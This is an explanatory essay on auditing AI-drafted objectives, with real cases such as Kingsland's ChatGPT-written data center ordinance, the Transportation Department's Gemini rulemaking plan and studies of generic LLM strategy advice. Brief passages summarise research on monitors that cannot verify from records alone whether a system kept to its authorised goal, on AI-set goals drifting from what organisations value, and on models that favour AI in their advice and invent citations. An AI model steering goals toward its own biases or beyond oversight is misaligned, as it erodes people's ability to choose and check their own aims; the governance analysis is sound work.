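# Auditing machine-drafted objectives in organizations and public agencies

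## What does it mean to audit an objective drafted by AI?

An objective is a statement of what an organization will try to achieve. Companies, ministries and city departments adopt objectives every year in strategies, budgets, scorecards and rules. Some now begin as drafts from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A machine-drafted objective is one whose content came mainly from an AI system and then went to a person or body for approval.

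A goal audit is an independent check of whether an objective is the right one, is soundly based and was properly adopted. The auditor examines one objective in a plan, not the AI system that drafted it. She works out how the objective got there and whether the organization has good reason to pursue it.

### The terms and the people

People use terms such as "goal" and "indicator" loosely in everyday speech, but OMB (2025), the White House budget office, defines them for US federal agencies in its Circular A-11. Under the circular, a goal is the result toward which an agency directs its effort, an indicator is a measurable value that shows the state of something, and a performance goal combines an indicator, a target level and a time period. Managers elsewhere tend to call a performance goal a target, meaning an objective with a number and a date. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a measure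 an organization uses to judge its progress. A plan combines objectives with the work, money and dates that go with them. Federal agencies, for instance, break down the long-term goals in their strategic plans into performance goals that cover two fiscal years.

In a fictional city, residents report potholes, dead streetlights and fallen branches to a repairs office, which sends out crews. The manager asks the office's AI assistant to draft a target for the coming year's plan. The assistant proposes "close 90% of repair requests within 14 days", and the manager approves it. The city presumably wants streets that people can use safely, but nobody wrote that down. The KPI, the share of requests closed within 14 days, is a proxy measure, meaning something countable that stands in for what people want.

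The assistant is the drafter, though the manager helped shape the draft by choosing what to ask for. The manager is also the approver, the person or body whose consent puts a drafted objective into force. In other organizations, the approver may be a board, a council or a minister. The auditor should be independent of both drafter and approver. Federal agencies also appoint a "goal leader" for each performance goal, but under OMB's definition that person is responsible for carrying out the goal, not for choosing it.

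People often say that an arrangement like the repairs office's has a "human in the loop". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, rejects the phrase as a yes-or-no safeguard because a person may set the goal, approve a plan, watch the work or inspect the result, and sees different information in each role. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of how it is carried out. It seems fair to add that, conversely, a supervisor who inspects every mended pothole learns very little about whether the office should have been mending something else.

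### Three different checks

Suppose that in March a crew fills a pothole on a quiet street and leaves a collapsed kerb outside a school until the following week. A parent complains, and someone checks whether the dispatcher made a good decision given what the office was trying to do. In January someone checks whether the office met its target for the year and finds that crews closed 91% of requests within 14 days. Both checks take the target as given, so the office can pass both and still spend a year on the wrong thing. Only a goal audit examines whether the target itself is right.

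People who evaluate development aid have long kept the last two checks apart. In the OECD's guide for evaluators, *Understanding the six criteria*, the question for effectiveness is "Is the intervention achieving its objectives?" and the question for relevance is "Is the intervention doing the right things?" The guide treats relevance as a prerequisite for effectiveness, but warns that a project can lack relevance and still run effectively. In one of its examples, vaccinating the last region where polio still spreads may be a global priority, while the people who live there would put water and sanitation first. The campaign could reach every child on its list without settling that disagreement. So the OECD asks evaluators to find out how the objectives came about, whose needs they address and what trade-offs the planners made. These questions apply about as well to a repairs office.

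A wrong goal does more damage than a wrong decision because many other decisions depend on it. The 14-day target will shape the crews' rota, the contract with the paving firm, the order in which software sorts the queue and perhaps the manager's own appraisal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes organizations as running on a hierarchy of goals, with ideals at the top, then strategic goals, tactical goals and finally operational goals that a crew can complete within days. Each level is supposed to serve the one above. If an AI system influences a goal near the top, it also influences many sub-goals, and the people who review those sub-goals have no particular reason to question the goal above them. For example, a dispatcher can do better against the 14-day target by postponing one slow, dangerous job to fit in three quick ones.

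Errors in higher-level goals are also harder to notice. An organization can soon tell whether an operational goal was right or wrong, but strategic goals, as Chin and colleagues point out, are vague and long-term, and remain hard to falsify well after they are adopted.

All of this holds for objectives that people draft, but a machine-drafted objective may have had less checking by the time it reaches the approver. A planning officer who writes a target usually has to ask the crews what they can manage, argue with finance and throw away a version or two, and afterwards somebody remembers why the number was chosen. With a machine draft, the approver may be the first person to consider the objective at all. Chin and colleagues describe organizations in which an AI-generated roadmap becomes the immediate source of the stated objectives, which then move away from what the organization values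 "without any single decision being clearly wrong". Their theoretical framework and handful of examples give a believable account of how this drift could happen, but don't establish how often it does.

They propose letting AI set low-level goals, provided people check them, and limiting it to an advisory role on higher-level ones. The repairs target shows why the two levels are hard to separate. It looks operational because it specifies a percentage and a number of days, but it commits the office to valuing speed over severity, which is one of the most strategic choices a repairs office makes.

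### What the approver has to supply

Cities already make promises of this kind, which they call service level agreements. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, write them in a standard form:

Pr(T ≤ z) ≥ β

The chance that the city deals with a request within z days must be at least β. For the repairs office, z is 14 and β is 0.9. Past records, the crew budget and a model of the queue can show which pairs of z and β the office could achieve, but not which pair it should choose. Liu and Garg stress that, on a fixed budget, better service for one kind of fault or one neighborhood means worse service for another, so these promises "encode policy decisions and tradeoffs". In their full version, z also varies with the type of fault and the neighborhood. Using a single z for all repairs is also a choice, even if nobody remembers making it, and it gives a flickering lamp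 and a hole in the road the same 14 days.

Two cities with identical records could reasonably choose different targets because they care about different things or weigh the same things differently. No further data would show that either city had made a mistake.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of AI oversight. *The Ineliminable Anchor* begins with a small proof. Suppose two runs of a system leave exactly the same record, but the system kept to its authorized goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. To tell them apart, it needs information from outside the record. Similarly, a bibliography entry for an invented paper can look just like an entry for a real one, and only a search of the literature will distinguish them. Policy goals are a harder case because someone is still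 setting the goal against which the output would be checked. Li and colleagues allow that people can evaluate a proposal, but argue that establishing the goal takes authority, a standing that the institution's own rules confer on a person or body.

An approver therefore has to supply a judgement about whose wait the city can tolerate and what it is willing to give up to shorten somebody else's. The approver also needs the standing to make that judgement on the city's behalf. The draft cannot contain either, and both are of little use unless the approver has the evidence, the time and the power to refuse. Li and colleagues repeat an established warning that people who sign without these can end up as "moral crumple zones", blamed for a system they never controlled.

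A capable assistant might read ten years of council minutes and resident surveys and give a better account of the city's priorities than the manager could. An approver would be foolish to ignore that account, but it would only describe what people have wanted up to now. Someone with the authority would still have to decide whether the city should keep those priorities, and at whose expense.

If choosing a goal involves values, an auditor who calls a target wrong may, too, only be putting her own preferences in place of the council's. But much of a goal audit concerns facts, such as whether closing requests quickly makes the streets safer. The hierarchy of goals also lets her judge the target against aims the city has already adopted, rather than her own. Where the target does depend on a value judgement, she can establish whether anyone made that judgement and whether that person was entitled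 to make it. An audit can go no further than that. Li and colleagues say their own framework cannot certify that a goal is legitimate, which society has to judge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This includes both following bad advice and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. When people review draft objectives, overlooking problems may matter more than following bad advice, because the draft does not show which objectives the assistant left out.

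A rubber stamp is an approval given without a check that could have led to refusal. The time spent matters little: a manager who spends an hour polishing the wording is still rubber-stamping if they would have signed whatever the number was, while one who worked out last month what the crews can do and which jobs cannot wait can sign in two minutes without doing so. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues similarly about human oversight in general, saying that evaluators should measure whether people detect problems and intervene well, and not count "the presence of an approval widget" as enough.

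Traceability means that an auditor can follow an objective back to its sources, prompts, edits and approvals. Contestability means that staff or affected people can challenge an objective and have it changed. A comment box provides this only if someone has the power to act on the comments.

### Questions for the repairs target

Closing a request is an office procedure, so an auditor would ask why the objective measures it and how closely it tracks actual street repairs. She would also ask why all requests count equally. New York's parks department, for example, publishes a deadline of 14 days for hazardous trees and 8 days for illegal tree damage, which seems backwards. Liu and Garg found that its inspectors generally got to the hazards sooner anyway, consistent with the hazards' higher risk ratings. If the inspectors had followed the published deadlines, the service would have been worse.

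The 90% in the draft is a customary figure. San Francisco and Philadelphia both aim to fix potholes within 3 days 90% of the time, while Houston uses past performance to set each deadline at a level its departments can meet 90% of the time. An assistant trained on public documents could have copied the figure from targets like these without calculating anything about this city, and the manager cannot tell from the draft whether it did. Houston's method guarantees a target that departments have shown they can meet but, as Liu and Garg observe, doesn't account for whether past performance was any good. Targets set by political bargaining may promise more than the crews can deliver.

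The target leaves out the last 10% of requests, for which it sets no limit, and anyone whose problem never becomes a request. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) examines how quickly people in New York and Chicago report faults to the city. Nobody records when a branch fell, so the study uses duplicate reports. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and the pace of repeat reports shows how readily people there report such problems. Some neighborhoods reported three times as quickly as others, even for similar problems, and in New York the quicker ones tended to be denser, richer, whiter and better educated. In the repairs office, the 14 days start when the request arrives. The office could reach 90% in every district while residents of the slow-reporting ones lived with the same kind of problem for much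 longer, and its own figures would not show the difference.

Auditing an objective includes asking what the alternatives were. The assistant offered only one target, so the manager had nothing to compare it with. The office could have set a shorter deadline for dangerous faults, a limit on the longest wait, or a target for the condition of the streets that does not depend on who complains. In simulations with New York's tree-inspection data, Liu and Garg found policies that were both more efficient and fairer between boroughs than what the city was doing. If the repairs office is in a similar position, a fairer and more efficient option exists, but nobody will find it by checking whether a single proposal is reasonable.

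An auditor also needs to establish who decided on the objective. The manager signed the streetlight target, but the assistant supplied the measure, the figure and the deadline, and left out unreported faults. If the manager can explain why two weeks is an acceptable wait for a repair, and why a tenth of repairs may take longer, then the manager decided on the target, regardless of who wrote it. If the only explanation is that the assistant proposed it, then no one with the authority to choose the city's target did so.

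## Where does AI already draft goals that people approve?

City councils, a US federal department and many companies have used AI to draft rules, budgets or performance measures, but they seldom announce it. Most known cases surfaced because a reporter asked for chat logs, an official volunteered the information or somebody pasted too much of the AI's output into a document. The fullest record comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia.

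### Kingsland's data center ordinance

In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions used in drafting their laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege. A handful sent screenshots, and many were still searching when he published. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent his whole ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh described these sessions that November in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

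As city manager, Spell runs Kingsland's administration, while an elected council votes on its laws. He also does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer, and he told Hsieh that ChatGPT took over some of the grunt work. Late in 2025 he began to hear talk of a data center coming to Kingsland, which had no standards for one. He wanted rules that addressed the worries about energy, water and the environment that had turned residents against data centers elsewhere. On 23 December he gave ChatGPT regulations that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia".

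On 9 March 2026, Kingsland's council voted 3-0, with one member absent, to pass an ordinance drafted mostly by ChatGPT. ChatGPT returned a draft in under a minute, and it wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble, the water and noise standards and the rules for testing generators. Spell officially submitted the ordinance. Just before the vote, a council member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work". Nobody had told the council that ChatGPT wrote it, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's findings for compliance staff.

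The member meant it as a compliment, but not knowing the author makes some questions hard to ask. For example, the ordinance required major data centers to be 500 feet from land zoned for housing, or 300 feet in some cases. To find out the reason for these distances, the council would have needed to know whether they came from DeKalb, ChatGPT or Spell, and whether they were chosen with Kingsland's streets in mind.

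DeKalb was still debating its own rules when Spell copied them. A later version from DeKalb County (2026) records the proposal's review. In August 2025, three of the county's five community councils asked for a deferral and two recommended rejecting it. The planning commission deferred the proposal in September. In October, four of the five councils still wanted a deferral, but the commission approved it in November. Planning staff also worked on it with the county's watershed department, the power company, the regional planning body, developers and the public. ChatGPT could adapt the wording for another city in a minute, but the consultation had been about DeKalb's water, power and neighborhoods, so Kingsland would have needed its own.

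Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which summarizes more of Hsieh's report, describes some of the results. The ordinance confined data centers of over 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial zone. Anyone who compared the draft with the code could have caught this. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that some staff use AI drafts without reading them, reviewing them, or adapting them to local conditions.

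A goal auditor might spend longer on another clause, which let the city manager waive the requirement for closed-loop cooling, a system that reuses its water. Concern about water helped prompt the ordinance, and this clause let one official set aside the main protection. A small city may have good reasons to want that flexibility, but council members would presumably want to know they were granting it.

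The council also voted without a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell says this ordinance may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April, Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper and learned about the missing hearing. Later that day, while writing a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

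That request has received most of the publicity, but it came after the ordinance and played no part in drafting it. It would be unfair to blame ChatGPT for the missing hearing, since councils also forgot hearings before chatbots existed, but a city attorney drafting the same ordinance would probably have mentioned one.

In early May, the city announced that staff had reviewed the ordinance and that "more work needs to be done" (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*). Staff questioned how it fit the city's zoning rules and whether the council had skipped steps before adopting it. Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days while it consulted the public. Tovey withdrew his application at about the same time. A few days earlier, the commander of the nearby naval submarine base had asked the mayor to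 postpone it, citing the local water supply and the electricity grid (The Current, 2026). *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

### Three yeses and a water fee

In the data center case, Spell at least chose the aim and the model text. For a second Kingsland ordinance, on backflow (used water running back into the public supply), ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time. Two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged.

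The city's water superintendent later told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee in the package should have been a one-time charge. Downing notes that the superintendent did not recognize another of the fees. Whether to charge residents once or every year is a minor policy question, but it looks as though nobody in Kingsland had decided it when the city adopted the draft containing the fee.

The city adopted some of the drafts in the logs more quickly. ChatGPT used a single prompt to write the city's policy under Title VI, which bans discrimination in federally funded programs. The city adopted it four days later with only the contact details changed. ChatGPT generated a policy on pregnant workers in about 15 seconds.

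Spell says that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text unedited when it meets his needs. Nothing is wrong with this in principle, because an approver can check a text thoroughly and find nothing to change.

The short chatbot sessions, some only three minutes long, seem to be weak evidence that oversight failed, although the AI Governance Institute treats them as a sign that it did. The logs record how long Spell spent with the chatbot, but not how long he or anyone else spent reading the result. Seventy-six days passed between the first data center draft and the vote, which was enough time for a careful review. The mistakes are better evidence that oversight failed. A review that compared the draft with the zoning code would have found the missing district, and one that included the water superintendent would probably have found the fee. Someone may well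 have read both ordinances to see whether they made sense, without checking whether they fit the city.

Spell was using a free account with a limited choice of models. A stronger model, given the zoning code, might well have detected that Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. It could not have determined that the superintendent wanted a one-time fee unless somebody had supplied that information.

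### Other councils

The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unknowingly passed an AI-drafted law before Kingsland's council did. In 2023, councilman Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. According to the South China Morning Post, his prompt was about 250 characters long and ChatGPT responded in about 15 seconds. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that Rosário presented the text unchanged, his colleagues passed it, and he told them the following week where it came from.

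The aim in that case was Rosário's own, and the other members could judge for themselves whether people should pay for stolen meters. They were less able to judge the surrounding clauses, because they had good reason to assume that somebody had thought those through.

San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, has been open about using ChatGPT. The Star's *ChatGPT helps prepare this mayor's talking points* (2025) reports that his aides ask it for talking points, that he wants a thousand city workers to use AI, and that the chatbot helped draft the city's $5.6 billion budget. Because a city ranks its goals in its budget, this might be a much bigger case than an ordinance about water meters. But "helped draft" could mean anything from proposing how to divide the money to tidying the introduction, and only the first would make any of the budget's objectives machine-drafted.

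San Francisco divided the work between AI and people more clearly. Its codes and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words and require departments to produce many reports that may not be needed. The City Attorney's Office explains in *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology* (2025) that an AI tool from Stanford's RegLab found every report the codes require. The office then asked the departments which ones were obsolete, duplicated or unnecessary, and proposed to delete or merge 174 of them, 36% of those it could amend.

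In San Francisco, the tool did the searching, and people who knew the reports judged which ones the city could do without. The task was also simpler than Kingsland's, because a department knows whether anyone reads its reports, while nobody in Kingsland had ever regulated a data center. The proposal still needed approval from the city's elected supervisors, who can be slow to give it. In 2026 they delayed a 362-page bill to clean up the municipal codes, as Waldron (2026) reports in *San Francisco supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite*.

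If an official doesn't disclose that AI wrote a draft, others may try to tell from the text. In September 2026 Dana Barrett, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, said that AI had written all or part of four items on the commission's agenda. One revised the county's code of ethics and another would have dissolved its ethics board. She had run them through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text came from AI. Marvin Arrington Jr., who had filed three of the four, replied that she had mistaken "a software-generated probability for proof", according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026).

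Arrington had a point, and not only about the software. Even if Barrett could prove that a chatbot wrote every word of the proposal to dissolve the ethics board, she wouldn't know whether Arrington had wanted to dissolve it for years and used the chatbot to write that up, or had asked for ideas on ethics reform and taken the first one. A goal audit has to distinguish these cases, which a detector can't do. At the meeting, the commissioners mostly argued about the policies, which was probably more useful.

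Officials sometimes reveal by accident that they used AI for drafting. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, used Claude earlier in 2026 for language in the annual defense bill and pasted some of the chatbot's advice into the public record along with it.

### The Transportation Department's plan for Gemini

The US Department of Transportation writes the safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In December 2025 it invited staff to a demonstration of how a version of Google's Gemini could help write them. More than 100 people came, including division heads and senior lawyers. ProPublica reported the plan, based on department records and interviews with six staff members.

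The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing that describes a rule an agency intends to make. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the rule's text. Another remembered the presenter estimating that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. One person took this to mean that rule writers would become proofreaders.

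Nobody seems to have measured the 80% to 90%, and it's unclear what it would be a percentage of. The figure could be the same whether a person or Gemini made the decision that matters, such as how often an airline must inspect a part. A person might write the one page that sets the inspection interval while Gemini writes nine pages of background, or Gemini might set the interval while the person corrects the punctuation.

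One employee recalled that the presenter also called most of what goes into the preambles of these documents "word salad". But the preamble is the part an auditor of objectives most needs, because it is where an agency explains what a rule is for and why it chose that rule over others. If a model writes a plausible justification after the agency has already chosen the rule, the auditor loses the best evidence of what the agency was thinking.

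At a meeting in January 2026, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ" and "We want good enough". He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, within 30 days. Complex rules can now take months or years.

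Whether the plan is reckless depends on how rule writers spent their time before. Some of it surely went to formatting and waiting. But rule writers told ProPublica that the work takes expertise in the subject and in existing law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, was more open to it and thought agencies should try the tools, but with a lot of skepticism.

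The plan relies on staff to catch Gemini's errors, but the department's workforce of 57,000 shrank by almost 4,000 people, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year from January 2025. Faster drafting also gives the remaining staff more drafts to check.

When ProPublica published its report in January, the department had already used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet released. It is not known how its staff checked the draft. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" for drafting rules with AI across the government, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing. By July, Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, had reported a wider concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend, both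 in court and to the public.

### Company measures made with AI

By spring 2023, some companies were already using AI to create key performance indicators (KPIs). That spring, Schrage, Kiron and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,043 managers in more than 25 industries and 100 countries and interviewed 17 executives for *The Future of Strategic Measurement*. Of the managers surveyed, 34% used AI to create new KPIs, and nine in ten of that group agreed that AI had improved their KPIs. Managers who created KPIs with AI also reported more benefits than the others did. For instance, 34% reported greater financial benefit, compared with 11% of the others, and 29% said that incentives were in line with objectives, compared with 6%.

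The survey figures are managers' opinions of their own projects. Nobody checked the accounts or asked the staff whose work the new KPIs measured. Firms with the data and the people to build KPIs with AI may already have been better run, so the survey cannot support its authors' claim that "Smarter KPIs lead to better outcomes". They produced it for MIT Sloan Management Review with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sponsored it and sells AI and strategy advice. Three of the five authors were BCG partners, and one co-led its AI business in North America. BCG had something to gain from these answers, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

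Individual cases show more about how AI can propose a goal. At the shipping company Maersk, managers had to decide whether terminals should load ships and trucks as fast as possible or make sure that they left on schedule. The company modeled both and found that reliable departures, with less loading equipment, would prevent bottlenecks further along the route, so it chose reliability. Maersk compared the two measures by their effects on the whole network, and its managers could see what they were choosing between. The fictional repairs office made a similar choice without noticing when it adopted a target for speed.

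A marketing team at Google had run out of ideas for fixing a large advertising investment that it knew was failing. It used a classification tree, a method that sorts cases by whichever features best predict the outcome. One surprisingly important measure was the share of ad showings in which a person saw and heard the whole ad. Avinash Kaushik, who led the team, says that performance rose 30 points within six months of following the recommendations. This is his own recollection, and the company could have changed other things in those months. Still, unlike most strategic goals, a measure that predicts which campaigns will fail can be tested on the next campaign.

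Neither case involved an LLM drafting a target in a plan. The authors did try that themselves, "with tongue only slightly in cheek", by asking ChatGPT to imagine the advertising executive David Ogilvy, OpenAI's Sam Altman and others brainstorming new ways to measure a customer's lifetime value, and they printed the unedited result in an appendix. The 34% figure dates from 2023 and covers AI of all kinds, mostly analysis of company data, judging by the examples. It is therefore weak evidence of how many companies now take objectives from a chatbot.

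Schrage and colleagues thought that the "human monopoly" on developing KPIs was already eroding, and wanted companies to oversee the measures themselves as well as performance against them. They suggested an executive group to supervise KPIs, and "KPIs for KPIs" to judge their quality. This is fairly close to a goal audit, but the executives would be examining their own goals. Every executive they interviewed said that their company had only just begun. The survey results do not include how often managers rejected AI-proposed KPIs.

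### How common is it?

More than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Gallup figures that Transformer cites. Most of that use probably has nothing to do with setting goals. Reporters asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs. Most of what they received showed staff doing mundane tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarizing meetings and softening the tone of emails, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

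A headcount can also understate AI's influence, because one person in the right job can change how a city makes its rules. Spell would count as one employee in a survey like Gallup's, but Hsieh judged that ChatGPT had probably written some or most of the language in a recent Kingsland ordinance picked at random.

The known cases are a poor sample. A city that used AI to draft its plan, checked every clause and told its council would get little press coverage, so the published cases probably lean towards failures. But Spell handed over all his logs, and some of the governments that refused may have worse ones, or just more cautious lawyers. Nobody knows whether the known cases are better or worse than typical. Most are also American, probably in part because public records laws there let reporters request officials' chats.

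Even a complete export has gaps. Spell's shows what he typed and what ChatGPT answered, but not what he read on paper or asked a colleague, so any checking he did that way would not appear in the logs. Private companies reveal even less, because reporters can't use records requests to find out whether a chatbot proposed the targets a board approved. Most of what outsiders know about those targets comes from what managers choose to tell them.

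## What can be wrong with an objective that looks sound?

Anyone can find some of a draft's errors by comparing it with the right document. Kingsland's ordinance, for example, named a zoning district that the city did not have. Other flaws are hard to detect even with a careful reading. An objective can be clear and measurable, with a deadline, and still be one that the assistant would have offered to any organization that asked. The repairs office's crews might meet their target without making the streets any safer. An auditor needs to know how such flaws arise, because the wording of the objective seldom reveals them.

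### Goals that would suit any organization

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested how far an LLM's strategic advice depends on the company that asks for it. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5 seven business choices, testing each choice 50 times per model. The choices were between new markets and the existing business; central and local authority; short-term and long-term returns; competition and partnership; radical and gradual innovation; a distinctive product and a cheap one; and replacing workers with machines and equipping the workers.

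The researchers reasoned that if the models were neutral, their answers would split about evenly. For most of the choices, the answers clustered tightly on one side. They overwhelmingly recommended that companies sell something distinctive instead of competing on cost, use technology to help workers instead of replacing them, and favor the long term however urgent the situation. The models' answers differed from one another only on whether to prioritize new markets or the existing business. The researchers call this pattern "trendslop", a tendency to pick fashionable ideas over reasoned ones.

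Better prompts made little difference. In more than 15,000 further trials with GPT-5, the researchers told the model it was the manager, demanded pros and cons, promised it a reward and swapped the order of the options. On distinctive products and on helping workers, no change cut the share of biased answers by as much as 2%. On the other five choices, the answers moved by 22% on average, largely because of the order of the options. Swapping the order cut the biased answer by 19%, but that doesn't make the advice better. In about 15,000 other trials, the researchers gave the model context, ranging from the name of an industry to a detailed description of the company. This shifted the answers by 11% on average, sometimes further towards the bias.

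Romasanta and colleagues explain these answers by saying that the web contains far more enthusiasm about unique products than about efficient supply chains, though Walmart and Costco grew rich on low costs. This is plausible, but the experiments measured the answers and did not trace their source.

Forcing ChatGPT to choose between two options limits what the study can show. When the researchers let it answer freely, it often recommended doing both, which they consider a trap because a firm that tries to be both cheap and distinctive may end up as neither. But recommending both might also be a fair reply to a question that says little about the company. A larger problem is that the researchers don't say which option suited which company. If long-term thinking was right for most of them, a good adviser would also have recommended it nearly every time, and an even split would have been no better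 than chance. A better test would be to describe pairs of companies that clearly need opposite strategies and see whether the advice changes. The small effect of context suggests that it often wouldn't.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. Instead of forcing a choice, the researchers asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions on what to study, which career to follow, where to invest or what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when it did. That could be good advice, so they also asked the models to estimate salaries, which they could check against US labor records. Jobs with AI titles paid 2.7% more than closely matched jobs without them, but swapping in the AI title raised the models' estimates by 10%. The models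 seem to have exaggerated a real difference. The researchers switched off or minimized step-by-step reasoning where they could, so models that reason for longer might do better. Still, if a machine-drafted plan includes an objective to adopt more AI, an auditor has some reason to ask for a justification.

Asking another chatbot may not provide much of a second opinion. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which different models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared models with people in simple games. With no reward for agreeing, the models' choices were much more alike than people's. People were also far better at deliberately choosing differently from one another, a skill that a company needs if it wants to stand out. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that in recent tests, leading models wrote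 coherent business strategies but struggled to set a company apart from its rivals. Models recommend that companies stand out, but this may be what they are least able to help with.

Objectives can be worded alike and still contain different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied code submitted to Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. It found that AI tools made the code look more alike but didn't make the contestants' ways of solving the problem more alike. An auditor therefore shouldn't judge an objective to be generic just because it is written in generic prose.

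A generic objective may still be right, since most cities should repair their potholes. To test whether an objective is generic, an auditor can replace the city's name with another city's. If the objective fits equally well, the auditor can ask what in the original city's records supports it.

### Meeting the target without doing the job

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

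Suppose the repairs office receives 1,000 requests in a year, of which 900 are routine and 100 are serious. If crews close every routine request within 14 days and no serious one, they have closed 90% and met the target. Now let a serious job count ten times as much as a routine one. The total need is

900 × 1 + 100 × 10 = 1,900 units

and the crews have met 900 of them, or 47%. Had they closed all 100 serious jobs and 800 of the routine ones, they would have met 1,800 units, or 95%. The KPI would still have been 90%.

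The worse result can happen without anyone cheating. If a serious job takes five times as long as a routine one, closing all 100 serious jobs and 800 routine ones takes as much crew time as 1,300 routine jobs. Closing only the 900 routine jobs also meets the target, so a short-staffed office will find it much easier to meet it by leaving the dangerous work undone.

The factor of ten is a judgement. With a factor of three, the office would have met 75% of the need, and with a factor of fifty, only 15%. But at any factor above one, 90% overstates what the crews achieved. The office could instead aim to meet 90% of the weighted need, or 1,710 units, which would require closing at least 81 serious jobs, but this would give staff a reason to label more jobs as serious.

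David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy measure can fail, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Regressional failure needs nothing more than noise. Suppose the office tries several crew rotas for a month each and keeps the one with the best score. The score M combines the rota's real quality, G, with luck, X, such as a dry month:

M = G + X

If G and X are independent and normally distributed, and luck averages zero, the best estimate of a rota's real quality is

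E[G | M = m] = μ + r(m − μ), where r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

Here μ is the average quality of all the rotas. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, r is 0.5, and a rota that scored 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. The rota with the highest score tends to be lucky as well as good. Longer trials would reduce the effect of luck.

Extremal failure happens when an organization pushes a measure beyond the range in which the measure used to work. Raising the share of requests closed from 60% to 80% might improve the streets. At 99%, crews might be filling potholes in the rain with patches that fail by spring, and the office couldn't have predicted this from its old data because it had never closed that large a share of requests.

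In causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. For example, a well-staffed office closes requests quickly and keeps its streets in good repair. If the manager raises the closure rate by marking requests as "referred to contractor", the streets don't improve. Before accepting a measure, an auditor can ask what staff would change to improve their score, and whether that change would help anyone outside the office.

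In adversarial failure, people exploit the objective for their own aims. If the paving firm earns a bonus for each closed request, it could record one long crack as six requests and close them all on time. Inspecting a sample of streets after repair would reveal this, but collecting more data on closed requests would not.

### References to studies that don't exist

An objective can also depend on facts that the assistant invented. LLMs produce plausible text, and citations have such a regular form that a model can make one up with a believable author, title and journal.

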